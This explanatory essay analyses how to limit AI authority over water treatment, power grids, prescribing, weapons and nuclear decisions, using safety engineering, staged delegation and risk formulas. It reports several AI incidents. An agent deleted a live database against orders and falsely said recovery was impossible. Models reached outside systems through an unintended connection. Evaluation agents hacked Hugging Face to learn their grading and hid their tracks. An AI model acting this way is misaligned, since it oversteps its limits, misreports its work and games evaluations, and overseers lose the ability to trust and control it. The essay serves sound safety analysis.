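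In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a programming agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and he had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. The loss was reversible, but he might have given up because of the agent's false message. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

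Separating the databases limits what the agent can reach. Safin and Balta propose a related tactic called write staging, in which an agent's changes are provisional at first. For example, an agent might prepare a pending case note that a caseworker can amend before submitting it. At the water works, the agent could mark a backup for deletion while the computer kept it for another 30 days, so the operator would have that long to notice the mistake instead of a second.

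An outage at Amazon in December 2025 was reversible but slow to fix. According to press reports, engineers in the company's cloud-computing business let its programming agent, Kiro, change a live system, and the agent deleted the system's environment to rebuild it. A tool that customers use to track their spending was unavailable in part of China for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. That may be right about the cause, but the permissions still gave the agent the authority to delete a live system. A 13-hour delay is tolerable for a spending tracker but could be too long for a power grid, where an operator may have only an hour to prevent a blackout.

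## Technical and legal limits on what AI may do

Engineers can limit an AI's authority by building equipment that won't carry out certain commands, whoever sends them. Suppose the AI at the water works now sets the disinfectant dose. The normal dose is 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the water that leaves for the town must stay below 4. Water spends 40 minutes on average in a well-mixed treatment tank, where the concentration changes each minute by about

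(dose − concentration) / 40

After a faulty software update, the AI commands a dose of 20. If nothing blocks the command, the concentration in the tank exceeds 4 milligrams per litre in about five minutes.

### Blocking or slowing the command

A one-way data link would block the command entirely. The link is typically a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back along it. The main control rods of the PUR-1 reactor sit behind such a link. With a one-way link, the AI can only advise, and the operator would have to type in the 20 herself. If the company wants the AI to set the dose directly, it has to open a path for commands, but it can restrict that path, for instance with a gateway that accepts one number and nothing else.

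The controller beside the dosing pump can then check the number against a permitted range. The company allows 1 to 6, because dirty river water uses up chlorine and sometimes needs a high dose. The controller cuts the 20 to 6, and the chlorine in the tank takes about 28 minutes to pass 4. If a rate limit also stops the dose from rising by more than 0.05 a minute, it takes about 74 minutes. Together, the two limits extend the time to harm from five minutes to more than an hour, and neither requires anyone to know what is wrong with the AI.

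Instead of trimming the command, the controller could reject it, hold the last dose and sound an alarm. This is usually better, since a command of 20 is good evidence that the AI has broken down, and silently trimming it would hide that. The company also has to cap the total change, unlike Boeing, which limited only the size of each MCAS movement.

An interlock on a town's water supply stops the chlorine dosing pump whenever the flow meter shows no water moving. Otherwise, chlorine would collect in the pipe and reach the town all at once when the flow resumed. Engineers write interlocks for hazards they have thought of, and this one does nothing while water is flowing.

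### Switching to a simpler controller

A dose of 6 is within the permitted range but too high for clean water. Run-time assurance handles such cases by monitoring the process and taking control from the AI while recovery is still possible. Lui Sha described a well-known version, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the process, a simple and thoroughly tested one stands by, and separate logic determines when to switch. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls use rules Boeing developed for the older 747.

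Simplex suits learned controllers because engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe. They have to prove that the simple one can recover from any state in which it might take over, and that the switch happens in time:

switching point = limit − fastest possible rise × time until the simple controller takes effect

With the dose capped at 6, the concentration can rise from its normal level by at most 0.1 a minute. If the chlorine analyser reports two minutes late, the logic checks once a minute and the dosing pump takes another minute to respond, the total delay is up to four minutes, so the switching point is 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.6. Tonight the reading reaches 3.6 after a little over an hour, and the simple controller returns the dose to 2.

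Without the range limit, a command of 20 could raise the concentration by 0.45 a minute, and the switching point would be 2.2. That is so close to the normal level that ordinary fluctuations would keep disconnecting an AI that was working properly, so the more sophisticated safeguard is practical only because of the simple limit on commands.

Somebody also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If it regains control automatically once the reading returns to normal, a faulty AI will send the same command again, much as MCAS did after the pilots released their switches. It is safer to leave the AI disconnected until a person finds out what went wrong.

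### An independent protection system

The switching logic may fail too, so an independent protection system, with its own analyser, logic and relay, cuts the dosing pump's power at 3.8. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in chemical plants and similar industries, ranks them by how rarely they fail when needed. A level 1 system fails fewer than one in 10 times it is needed, a level 2 system fewer than one in 100, and so on up to level 4.

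Many faults in a protection system stay hidden until someone tests it or the plant needs it. For a simple system, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between full tests. With one such fault every 100 years and a test every year, the probability is 0.005, which is good enough for level 2. If the company lets the tests slip to once every five years, it is 0.025, and the same equipment reaches only level 1.

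Under IEC 61511, a plant's safety analysis must assume that a controller fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) on average, unless the owner has built the controller to that standard. The four good years at Yokkaichi therefore wouldn't allow a plant to use a weaker protection system.

Cutting off the chlorine is safe only for a while, since undisinfected water can carry disease. If the town needs at least 0.5 milligrams per litre, the tank stays above that for about 80 minutes after the relay trips, so the operator has that long to start dosing by hand. CISA advises owners to ensure that every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance what level of poor performance triggers the change.

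### What defeats the layers

Several layers give strong protection only if they fail independently. Suppose the AI sends a dangerous command once a year, the switching logic misses one in 10 and the protection system misses one in 200. The town then gets an overdose about once in 2,000 years. But suppose all three rely on the same analyser, which sticks at a low reading once in 50 years. The AI then raises the dose because the water seems to need more chlorine, and the other two layers don't detect the error. The town now gets an overdose about every 50 years, however well the three layers otherwise work. Only the range limit still works, because it doesn't use the analyser.

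The company chose the limit of 6 for dirty water, so it still allows an overdose in clean water. The company could tie the limit to the cloudiness of the river, but this would add another sensor that can fail.

Technicians sometimes have to bypass a protection system to test or repair it. Two days of bypass a year add 2/365, or about 0.0055, to the probability of 0.005 calculated above. This more than doubles the probability and takes the system out of level 2, even if technicians always remember to remove the bypass.

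A limit also fails if the system it limits can change it. In 2017, attackers who had broken into a Saudi petrochemical plant put malicious software on its safety controllers. A physical key switch should have blocked reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed it. An AI agent could similarly change its own limits if its login gives it access to the settings page where the company stores them. The limits should be stored on a device for which the agent has no password. An AI's effective authority can also exceed what anyone granted. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents describes how the company's models got into real outside systems through an internet connection that their test environment wasn't supposed to have.

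CISA recommends logging an AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. This doesn't stop a bad command, but investigators can use the logs to identify who or what sent it.

### Handing over control in stages

A company can also limit an AI's authority by increasing it in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the last. At the water works, the steps might look like this:

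| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel | Calculates doses that go nowhere | Engineers can explain every large difference from the operators' doses |
| Advice | Proposes doses to the operator | Good advice has the predicted effect, and operators refuse planted errors |
| Limited control | Sets the dose between 1.8 and 2.2 | The backup has never had to take over without a known cause, and operators have practised dosing by hand |
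| Wider control | Sets the dose between 1 and 6 | The same results in every season |

Running the AI in parallel is safe, but it can't reveal the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell described, because those can appear only when the AI's own commands change the process. Giving the AI control within a narrow range, as the third stage does, is therefore part of the test as well as a safeguard.

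As at Yokkaichi, a clean record can rule out only fairly frequent failures. If an AI with failure probability p gets through n independent cases without a failure, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 nights without a failure, the company can be fairly confident that the AI fails on fewer than one night in 100. To have the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one night in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 nights without a failure, or 82 years, and the count would restart whenever the model was retrained. Staged delegation can therefore show that an AI is usually right, but the company has to rely on the limits and the protection system to guard against rare disasters.

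### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is applying staged delegation to medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In October 2026 it let an AI from the company Nolla Health start issuing prescriptions for acne to adults who haven't seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

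| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Later patients, until 5 October 2027 | Reviews a sample every week |

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, also reports three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different schedule. Two physicians approve each prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples of at least 10 percent in the third. To leave the first stage, the AI must reach a set number of patients, agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time, and have missed no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that require a human. A severe adverse event sends the pilot back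 to full physician review.

The technical limits resemble those at the water works. The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, which works like a range limit. Fixed rules block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne, which works like an interlock. The rules also share the interlock's weakness, because if a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, the AI and the rules rely on the same wrong answer.

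The first stage will provide little evidence about the cases that matter most. If three of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the system stops all three, it has met the standard. But a system that missed half of such patients would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping all three. Simulated patients could fill this gap, and the office says independent auditors stress-test the safeguards. Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it. It would be a better measure if physicians wrote down their own choice before seeing the AI's.

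The third stage will catch rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is seriously wrong. Reviewing a 10 percent sample would catch such an error about once every ten months, though a patient might complain sooner. That delay may be acceptable for a skin cream that people can stop using. The office says it becomes less willing to test an AI as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo.

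Utah's earlier pilots let AI renew existing prescriptions. One of them, run by Doctronic, covers nearly 200 drugs and was originally due to leave its first phase after a total of 250 prescriptions, little more than one per drug. The office has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 percent agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

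In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly because a physician was still checking every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state's AI office said the incidents reported so far posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. The physician's checks address the board's concern about missing oversight in the first phase, but that concern applies mostly to the later phases.

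Every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence, even in the third stage, when that physician will have seen few of them. Companies must also carry insurance or set money aside for claims. These rules give an injured patient someone to sue, but they don't put a doctor's judgement behind each prescription. Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe these drugs.

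### Rules for infrastructure

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partner agencies gives the most specific advice for plants. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. It also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to buy AI features that they can turn off themselves. The guidance is voluntary, but after an accident an insurer or a court might ask an owner why they ignored it.

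The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, note that the Act doesn't ban fully automated operation. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, to build in limits that the system cannot override. The overseers need training and the authority to intervene. The Act also calls for them to be aware of automation bias, though Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness removes only part of the bias.

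The AI at the water works may not count as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people, which fits an AI that sets the chlorine dose. But its preamble says safety components of infrastructure protect it without being necessary for it to function, and gives monitors of water pressure as an example. A controller that runs the process every minute is necessary, so a company could argue that the strictest rules apply to its pressure alarm but not to the AI that sets the dose.

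Under the 2024 text, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for infrastructure and several other uses, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The 2024 text mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, so a delay would also exempt more systems.

Technical standards are more precise than either document, but companies can usually choose whether to follow them. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, a recent international report on AI and functional safety discusses placing safety functions that contain no AI around AI-controlled equipment, like the relay on the dosing pump.

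### Weapons and nuclear launch

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. In the United States, the main policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains the directive's three categories of weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon does the same while a person watches and can stop it.

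The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version and co-author of the aircraft-identification experiment, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) includes a flow chart to identify which ones. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive doesn't define the appropriate level of judgment and that officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

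This flexibility leaves hard cases unresolved. Suppose an operator sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Just Security raises the question of whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they did, software would decide which vehicles had belonged to the formation the operator chose.

Policy may also be the only limit on a weapon's autonomy. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator makes the final decision to attack. A commander under pressure could change that arrangement much faster than an engineer could add a missing capability. In mid-2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and in late July Just Security described the update as still pending.

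The United States has stated its policy on nuclear launch more firmly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decisions about their use.

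The US-Chinese statement is a political commitment with no definitions or inspections. It is also narrower than the American policy because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. A president might decide alone but rely on an AI's picture of incoming missiles. Like the operator at Riverside, the president would then have the right to refuse but no reason to do so.

Presidential policies can also change quickly. The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, published with its October 2024 memorandum on AI, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. A successor memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The 2024 statement by Congress doesn't depend on either memorandum.

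### Should the law always require a person?

One argument for mandatory human control is that a person can recognise a situation the designers never imagined. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and reported a false alarm. He was right; sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. The other argument is that if the law requires a named person to authorise an action, that person has a reason to ask questions, and everyone else knows whom to hold to account.

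Opponents such as Green reply that human control is often nominal. Petrov had his own knowledge to check the computer against and was free to use it. A law can require a person in his role, but it can't easily guarantee that the person will have that knowledge or the freedom to use it.

A person may also be too slow to respond. Directive 3000.09 therefore exempts some supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly accept full automation for balancing a power grid within milliseconds. They would require human approval for decisions with severe consequences, such as how to restore service after a blackout, and in a crisis they want people to set the goals and limits within which the AI works.

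This division works well unless a decision must be made quickly and has severe consequences. Disconnecting part of a city to save the rest of a grid can cut off hospitals, and it may have to happen within seconds, too quickly for a person to approve it. People can instead decide beforehand which districts lose power first, at what voltage, and which hospitals stay connected, and leave the switching to equipment that follows those instructions. Grid operators already do this with relays that disconnect customers automatically when the frequency or voltage drops too far, although FirstEnergy had none in 2003.

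## Which combinations create catastrophic exposure

An AI that needs approval for every action can be more dangerous than one that acts alone. Catastrophic exposure, the number of very large accidents to expect in a year, depends on four quantities:

exposure per year = N × p × (1 − c) × q

| Symbol | Meaning | What mostly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Actions the AI proposes or takes in a year | How many jobs it has and how often it acts |
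| p | Chance that an action is seriously wrong | The model, the sensors and how unusual the conditions are |
| c | Chance that a person or safeguard stops a wrong action in time | Authority, speed and the independence of the safeguards |
| q | Chance that an unstopped error becomes a catastrophe | Reversibility and how many people the error reaches |

N includes decisions to do nothing, since waiting can also cause harm.

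Suppose the AI at the water works makes 10,000 decisions a year, a little more than one an hour, and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. It then makes ten serious mistakes a year, and the company can try to stop them in several ways:

| Arrangement | Wrong actions stopped | Left unstopped each year |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reviews every proposal without hurry | 90% | 1 |
| The operator approves proposals in a hurry | 40% | 6 |
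| The AI acts alone, behind an independent limiter | 99% | 0.1 |
| The same, but the AI and the limiter share a sensor | 89.1% | 1.09 |

In the last row, the shared sensor causes one of the ten errors and also keeps the limiter from detecting it. The limiter stops 99 percent of the other nine, which leaves 0.09, so 1.09 errors get through, about eleven times as many as would without the shared sensor.

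Ranking these arrangements by the AI's authority therefore doesn't rank them by risk. The AI has the same granted authority in the first two rows, but six times as many errors get through when the operator hurries. It has the most authority in the third row, where the fewest errors get through. The numbers are invented, though 40 percent is close to what Skitka's students managed when they had ten seconds to respond.

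### What the formula can and cannot estimate

If one unstopped error in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, hurried approval causes one about every 170 years and the independent limiter about one every 10,000 years. But a single value of q assumes that the errors that get through are no worse than the others. A stuck sensor probably causes worse errors than most, because the AI repeats the mistake for as long as the sensor stays stuck. It is safer to calculate each type of error separately and add the results:

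exposure per year = N × [p₁(1 − c₁)q₁ + p₂(1 − c₂)q₂ + …]

If one in ten of the sensor errors and one in 1,000 of the other errors become catastrophes, the arrangement with the shared sensor causes a catastrophe about every ten years. Nearly all of that risk comes from the sensor, so the company would gain far more from giving the limiter its own sensor than from buying a more accurate AI model.

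Changing one quantity can also change another. If a better model makes only one serious mistake a year instead of ten, the operator may start approving its proposals without looking. If she then stops 40 percent of its mistakes instead of 90 percent, 0.6 a year get through instead of 1. The town's risk falls by only 40 percent, even though the model makes a tenth as many serious mistakes. Similarly, an AI that no longer has to wait for approval may act every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. At the same error rate, about one error a year would get past the independent limiter instead of 0.1. Such frequent actions are usually smaller, though, so fewer of them would be seriously wrong.

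The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting any probability on catastrophic AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that a sound probability needs either many similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that neither exists for AI risk. Forecasters' estimates therefore often differ by a factor of ten or more.

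Their objection applies mostly to q. A plant owner can count the AI's actions, and can estimate p and c by checking its decisions and planting errors. But nobody can measure q, how often an unstopped error becomes a catastrophe, by letting errors run their course. When the owner compares two arrangements for the same equipment and the same types of error, q is about the same in both and cancels out. The formula is therefore much better for choosing between arrangements than for predicting the number of catastrophes in a century.

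### Expected value and the cost of doing nothing

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provided a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It uses how often each misses a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, how likely a failure is in the first place, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. A simple version that counts only the costs of mistakes is

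expected cost = P·m·M + (1 − P)·f·F

where P is the chance of a failure, m the share of failures missed, f the false-alarm rate, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm.

Suppose the main to the east side of town bursts on one night in 1,000, and a burst that nobody isolates in time costs $500,000. The operator misses 30 percent of bursts and closes the valve needlessly on one normal night in 1,000. An automatic valve misses 1 percent of bursts but closes needlessly on one normal night in 100. A needless closure costs $1,000 if the east side is all houses, and $100,000 if it includes the hospital.

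| Expected cost per night | Operator | Automatic valve |
|---|---|---|
| Houses only | $151 | $15 |
| Including the hospital | $250 | $1,004 |

The company should automate the valve in the first case and leave it to the operator in the second, although the valve makes the same errors in both. If a second sensor reduced needless closures to one in 1,000 nights without causing more misses, the automatic valve would cost $105 a night with the hospital included, and would again be the better choice.

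The exposure formula includes only very large accidents, so it omits smaller losses that could be a good reason not to automate, such as cutting off 300 houses for an hour. Expected value treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1,000, even if the larger loss would destroy the town. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. A company could, for example, reject any arrangement that makes a catastrophe too likely, then choose the cheapest of the rest.

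### Combinations of authority, speed and reversibility

| What the AI does | Authority | Time to harm | Can anyone undo it? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts tomorrow's water demand | Informs | Hours | Yes | Low |
| Moves the setpoint for the tank level | Acts | Hours | Yes | Low |
| Adjusts the pump speed within a narrow range | Acts | Minutes | Yes | Low |
| Sets the disinfectant dose | Acts | Minutes, or over an hour with limits | Only before the water leaves | Moderate with an independent cut-off, high without |
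| Recommends firing at an aircraft | Recommends | About a minute | No | High |
| Switches power lines across a region | Acts | Seconds | Not after the grid has collapsed | Very high without an independent stop |

These ratings are judgements that depend on the details. An AI that advises on firing at an aircraft has less authority than one that controls a pump, but its errors are much more dangerous because the crew has little time to check its advice and nobody can undo a missile strike.

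Exposure is highest when an AI's errors cause harm quickly, are hard to reverse and affect many people, and no independent safeguard can stop them. If harm comes too fast for a person to react and there is no safeguard, c is close to zero. If the damage is permanent and widespread, q is high. These effects multiply, so exposure is ten times higher when no errors are stopped than when careful review stops 90 percent of them. If an unstopped error is also 100 times more likely to become a catastrophe, exposure is 1,000 times higher, even though the AI makes no more mistakes.

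How far an error spreads depends on what relies on the equipment as well as on its size. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that failures in electricity and communications often spread to other services. A power failure can stop the water pumps in every town on the grid, whereas a pump failure leaves one town short of water. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a less obvious example, in which AI controls the water supply that cools a data centre. If that AI fails, the AI systems running in the data centre could shut down too, including any that operate other infrastructure.

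### One error at many sites

Sharing one AI model can turn separate local failures into one large failure. In the earlier example of 200 towns, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a bad failure on any night, suppose there are only enough water trucks for five towns. If the controllers fail independently, the chance that six or more fail on the same night is about one in 12 trillion. If they fail only when a faulty update makes all 200 fail together, that chance is one in 10,000.

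*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, called common-mode failure, from a cascade, in which the failure of one service causes another to fail. The two need different remedies. Using different AI models in different towns helps against a faulty update, while backup generators help keep the pumps running when the electricity fails. The paper also warns against treating the collapse of infrastructure as proof of human extinction. Anyone who claims that extinction would follow has to explain why people couldn't survive and rebuild.

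Safeguards can spread a failure too. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks in critical infrastructure, describes how neighbouring protective systems may reinforce each other's reactions. Suppose two utilities each use AI to protect their own lines. One AI disconnects a line that is close to overheating, which pushes more power onto the other utility's lines. The second AI then disconnects a line as well, pushing the power back. Both areas black out even though each AI correctly protected its own equipment. Empirical evidence about AI spreading failures between systems remains sparse, according to the review.

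Buying AI systems from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models already underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and that separately developed models may share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

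| Data source | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford comparison of models | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| A comparison by the company Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

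This matters for companies that use one AI to check another. Kim and colleagues also had language models grade each other's answers. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same ones. Similarly, an AI that supervises the water works' controller could approve a dangerous dose because it would have chosen the same one. An analyser that measures the chlorine directly would not share that error.

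In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the paper measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which produces a high correlation even between forecasters who share no particular flaw. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low when the event happened and too high when it didn't.

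*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that researchers have to choose how much agreement to expect from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of easy questions correctly and 30 percent of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is right on 60 percent of questions overall. If their errors were unrelated, they would be both right or both wrong on 52 percent of questions. Instead, they match on 70 percent, only because the same questions are hard for both.

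Question difficulty is less likely to explain why models choose the same wrong answer, as they did in the study by Kim and colleagues, though some wrong answers may be more tempting than others. The reason often doesn't matter to a plant owner. In the example, both models are wrong together on 25 percent of questions, compared with 16 percent if their errors were unrelated. If a controller and its AI checker both fail on difficult nights, the checker is least useful when the town needs it most. The reason does matter when the owner chooses a remedy, because changing suppliers won't help if both systems fail due to the difficulty of the night.

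These studies used exam questions, job applications and forecasts, so they don't measure how often two plant controllers would fail together. But they do show that an owner who counts on two AI systems failing independently should test whether they do.

### Can a few deployments carry most of the danger?

Discussions of AI risk often begin with how many people use it. The exposure formula supports a different argument:

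1. A catastrophe requires a consequential action or omission.
2. Authority, speed and reversibility determine how far an error runs.
3. None of these depends on how many people use AI.

If all three premises hold, a few high-authority systems can be more dangerous than many chatbots. Suppose a million office chatbots each let through one serious error a year, and one in 10 billion of those errors becomes a catastrophe. Suppose also that ten controllers like the one with the shared sensor each let through 1.09 errors a year, and one in 1,000 of those becomes a catastrophe. The ten controllers then account for 99 percent of the exposure.

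That result depends on the figure of one in 10 billion, which nobody has measured. If it were one in 10 million, the assistants would cause about nine times as many catastrophes as the controllers. A few deployments could therefore account for most of the danger, but this argument doesn't establish that they do.

**Shared errors in advice.** The first premise is almost true by definition, since it counts omissions, but it doesn't require the AI to take the action itself. Suppose 300 power companies ask the same language model when to shut down their plants for maintenance. The model wrongly predicts a mild January, so all 300 shut down plants in the same week. A cold spell then leaves the region without enough power, and a plant that engineers have taken apart may need two weeks to restart. The model only gave advice, and each company made a reasonable decision.

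Each adviser here had little authority, but the model's effective authority was large because so many companies followed it. Anyone looking for the most dangerous deployments should therefore count both the systems that control equipment and the people who rely on the same model for the same decision. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the danger of shared weaknesses and compare it to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same software.

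**Resilience.** The second premise leaves out how well other people have prepared. If the town has a second reservoir that holds three days' supply, an AI that empties the tank causes an inconvenience. The AI's authority, the speed of its error and the difficulty of refilling the tank are unchanged, but q is much lower. Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience the centre of their policy, partly because it helps whatever caused the failure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they admit that governments have done little about it so far. They list hospitals and power grids among the systems that have too little protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

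Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon cause catastrophes, mainly because organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as those based on predictions of crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also describe Epic's AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

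"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an AI has to perform well in less important jobs before anyone gives it a critical one. For the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, it predicts that engineers will keep building narrow automatic tools while people control the whole system. Yokkaichi's six months of human review and the very small rod at Purdue's research reactor fit this description well.

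AI Futures Project, which expects much faster AI progress, objects in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption whatever the most cautious ones do. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. It also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users.

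A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still makes the decision, so the 76 percent figure is weak evidence about closed-loop control. But average caution can hide a large danger, as the reply argues. Suppose 100 similar plants each use an AI that makes ten errors a year. At 99 of them, an independent limiter cuts the errors that get through to 0.1 a year, while the last plant has no safeguard. That plant would account for slightly more than half of all the unstopped errors, so an accurate survey finding that 99 percent of plants are careful would offer little reassurance.

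Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, although it involves some of the fastest and least reversible decisions. They also accept that a single AI agent controlling nearly every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, but they consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the data loss.

**Danger without many users.** Their later essay on government intervention gives more support to the third premise. In it, they explain that their argument about slow adoption was about jobs and the economy. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

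In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation graded them. That year's incidents led Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) to make a further concession. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, as opposed to widespread use, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

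Kapoor and Narayanan still think that problems with AI will become visible while they are small. They point out that the agents covered their tracks badly, did no serious harm and caused a public outcry. That is some evidence for their view, but it comes from computer systems whose owners could investigate and repair the damage. With equipment that can do irreversible harm in seconds, the first visible problem may already be a catastrophe. People will get an earlier warning only if the equipment also has near misses and someone reports them.

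The third premise is true of a single system, since a controller's authority over a pump doesn't change when other people start using chatbots. But the total danger grows with adoption, because each new system increases N and a shared error reaches more places. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. About half of the agents people downloaded were meant for unrestricted environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many of the tools were for finance and business, where most errors are probably recoverable.

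Wide use of AI can also increase its authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a rule requiring human approval for every action will usually fail, because either the person approves everything or a competitor with a less safe system wins the business. If ten water companies save money by dropping human approval, the eleventh will find it harder to keep requiring it.

### The harm of withholding automation

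Focusing on high-authority systems could lead a company or regulator to refuse automation that would save lives. In the example with only houses on the east side, keeping the operator in charge of the valve costs the town about $136 a night, or $50,000 a year, more than the automatic valve. When harm comes within seconds, as with the unconscious F-16 pilot, refusing automation usually means nobody acts.

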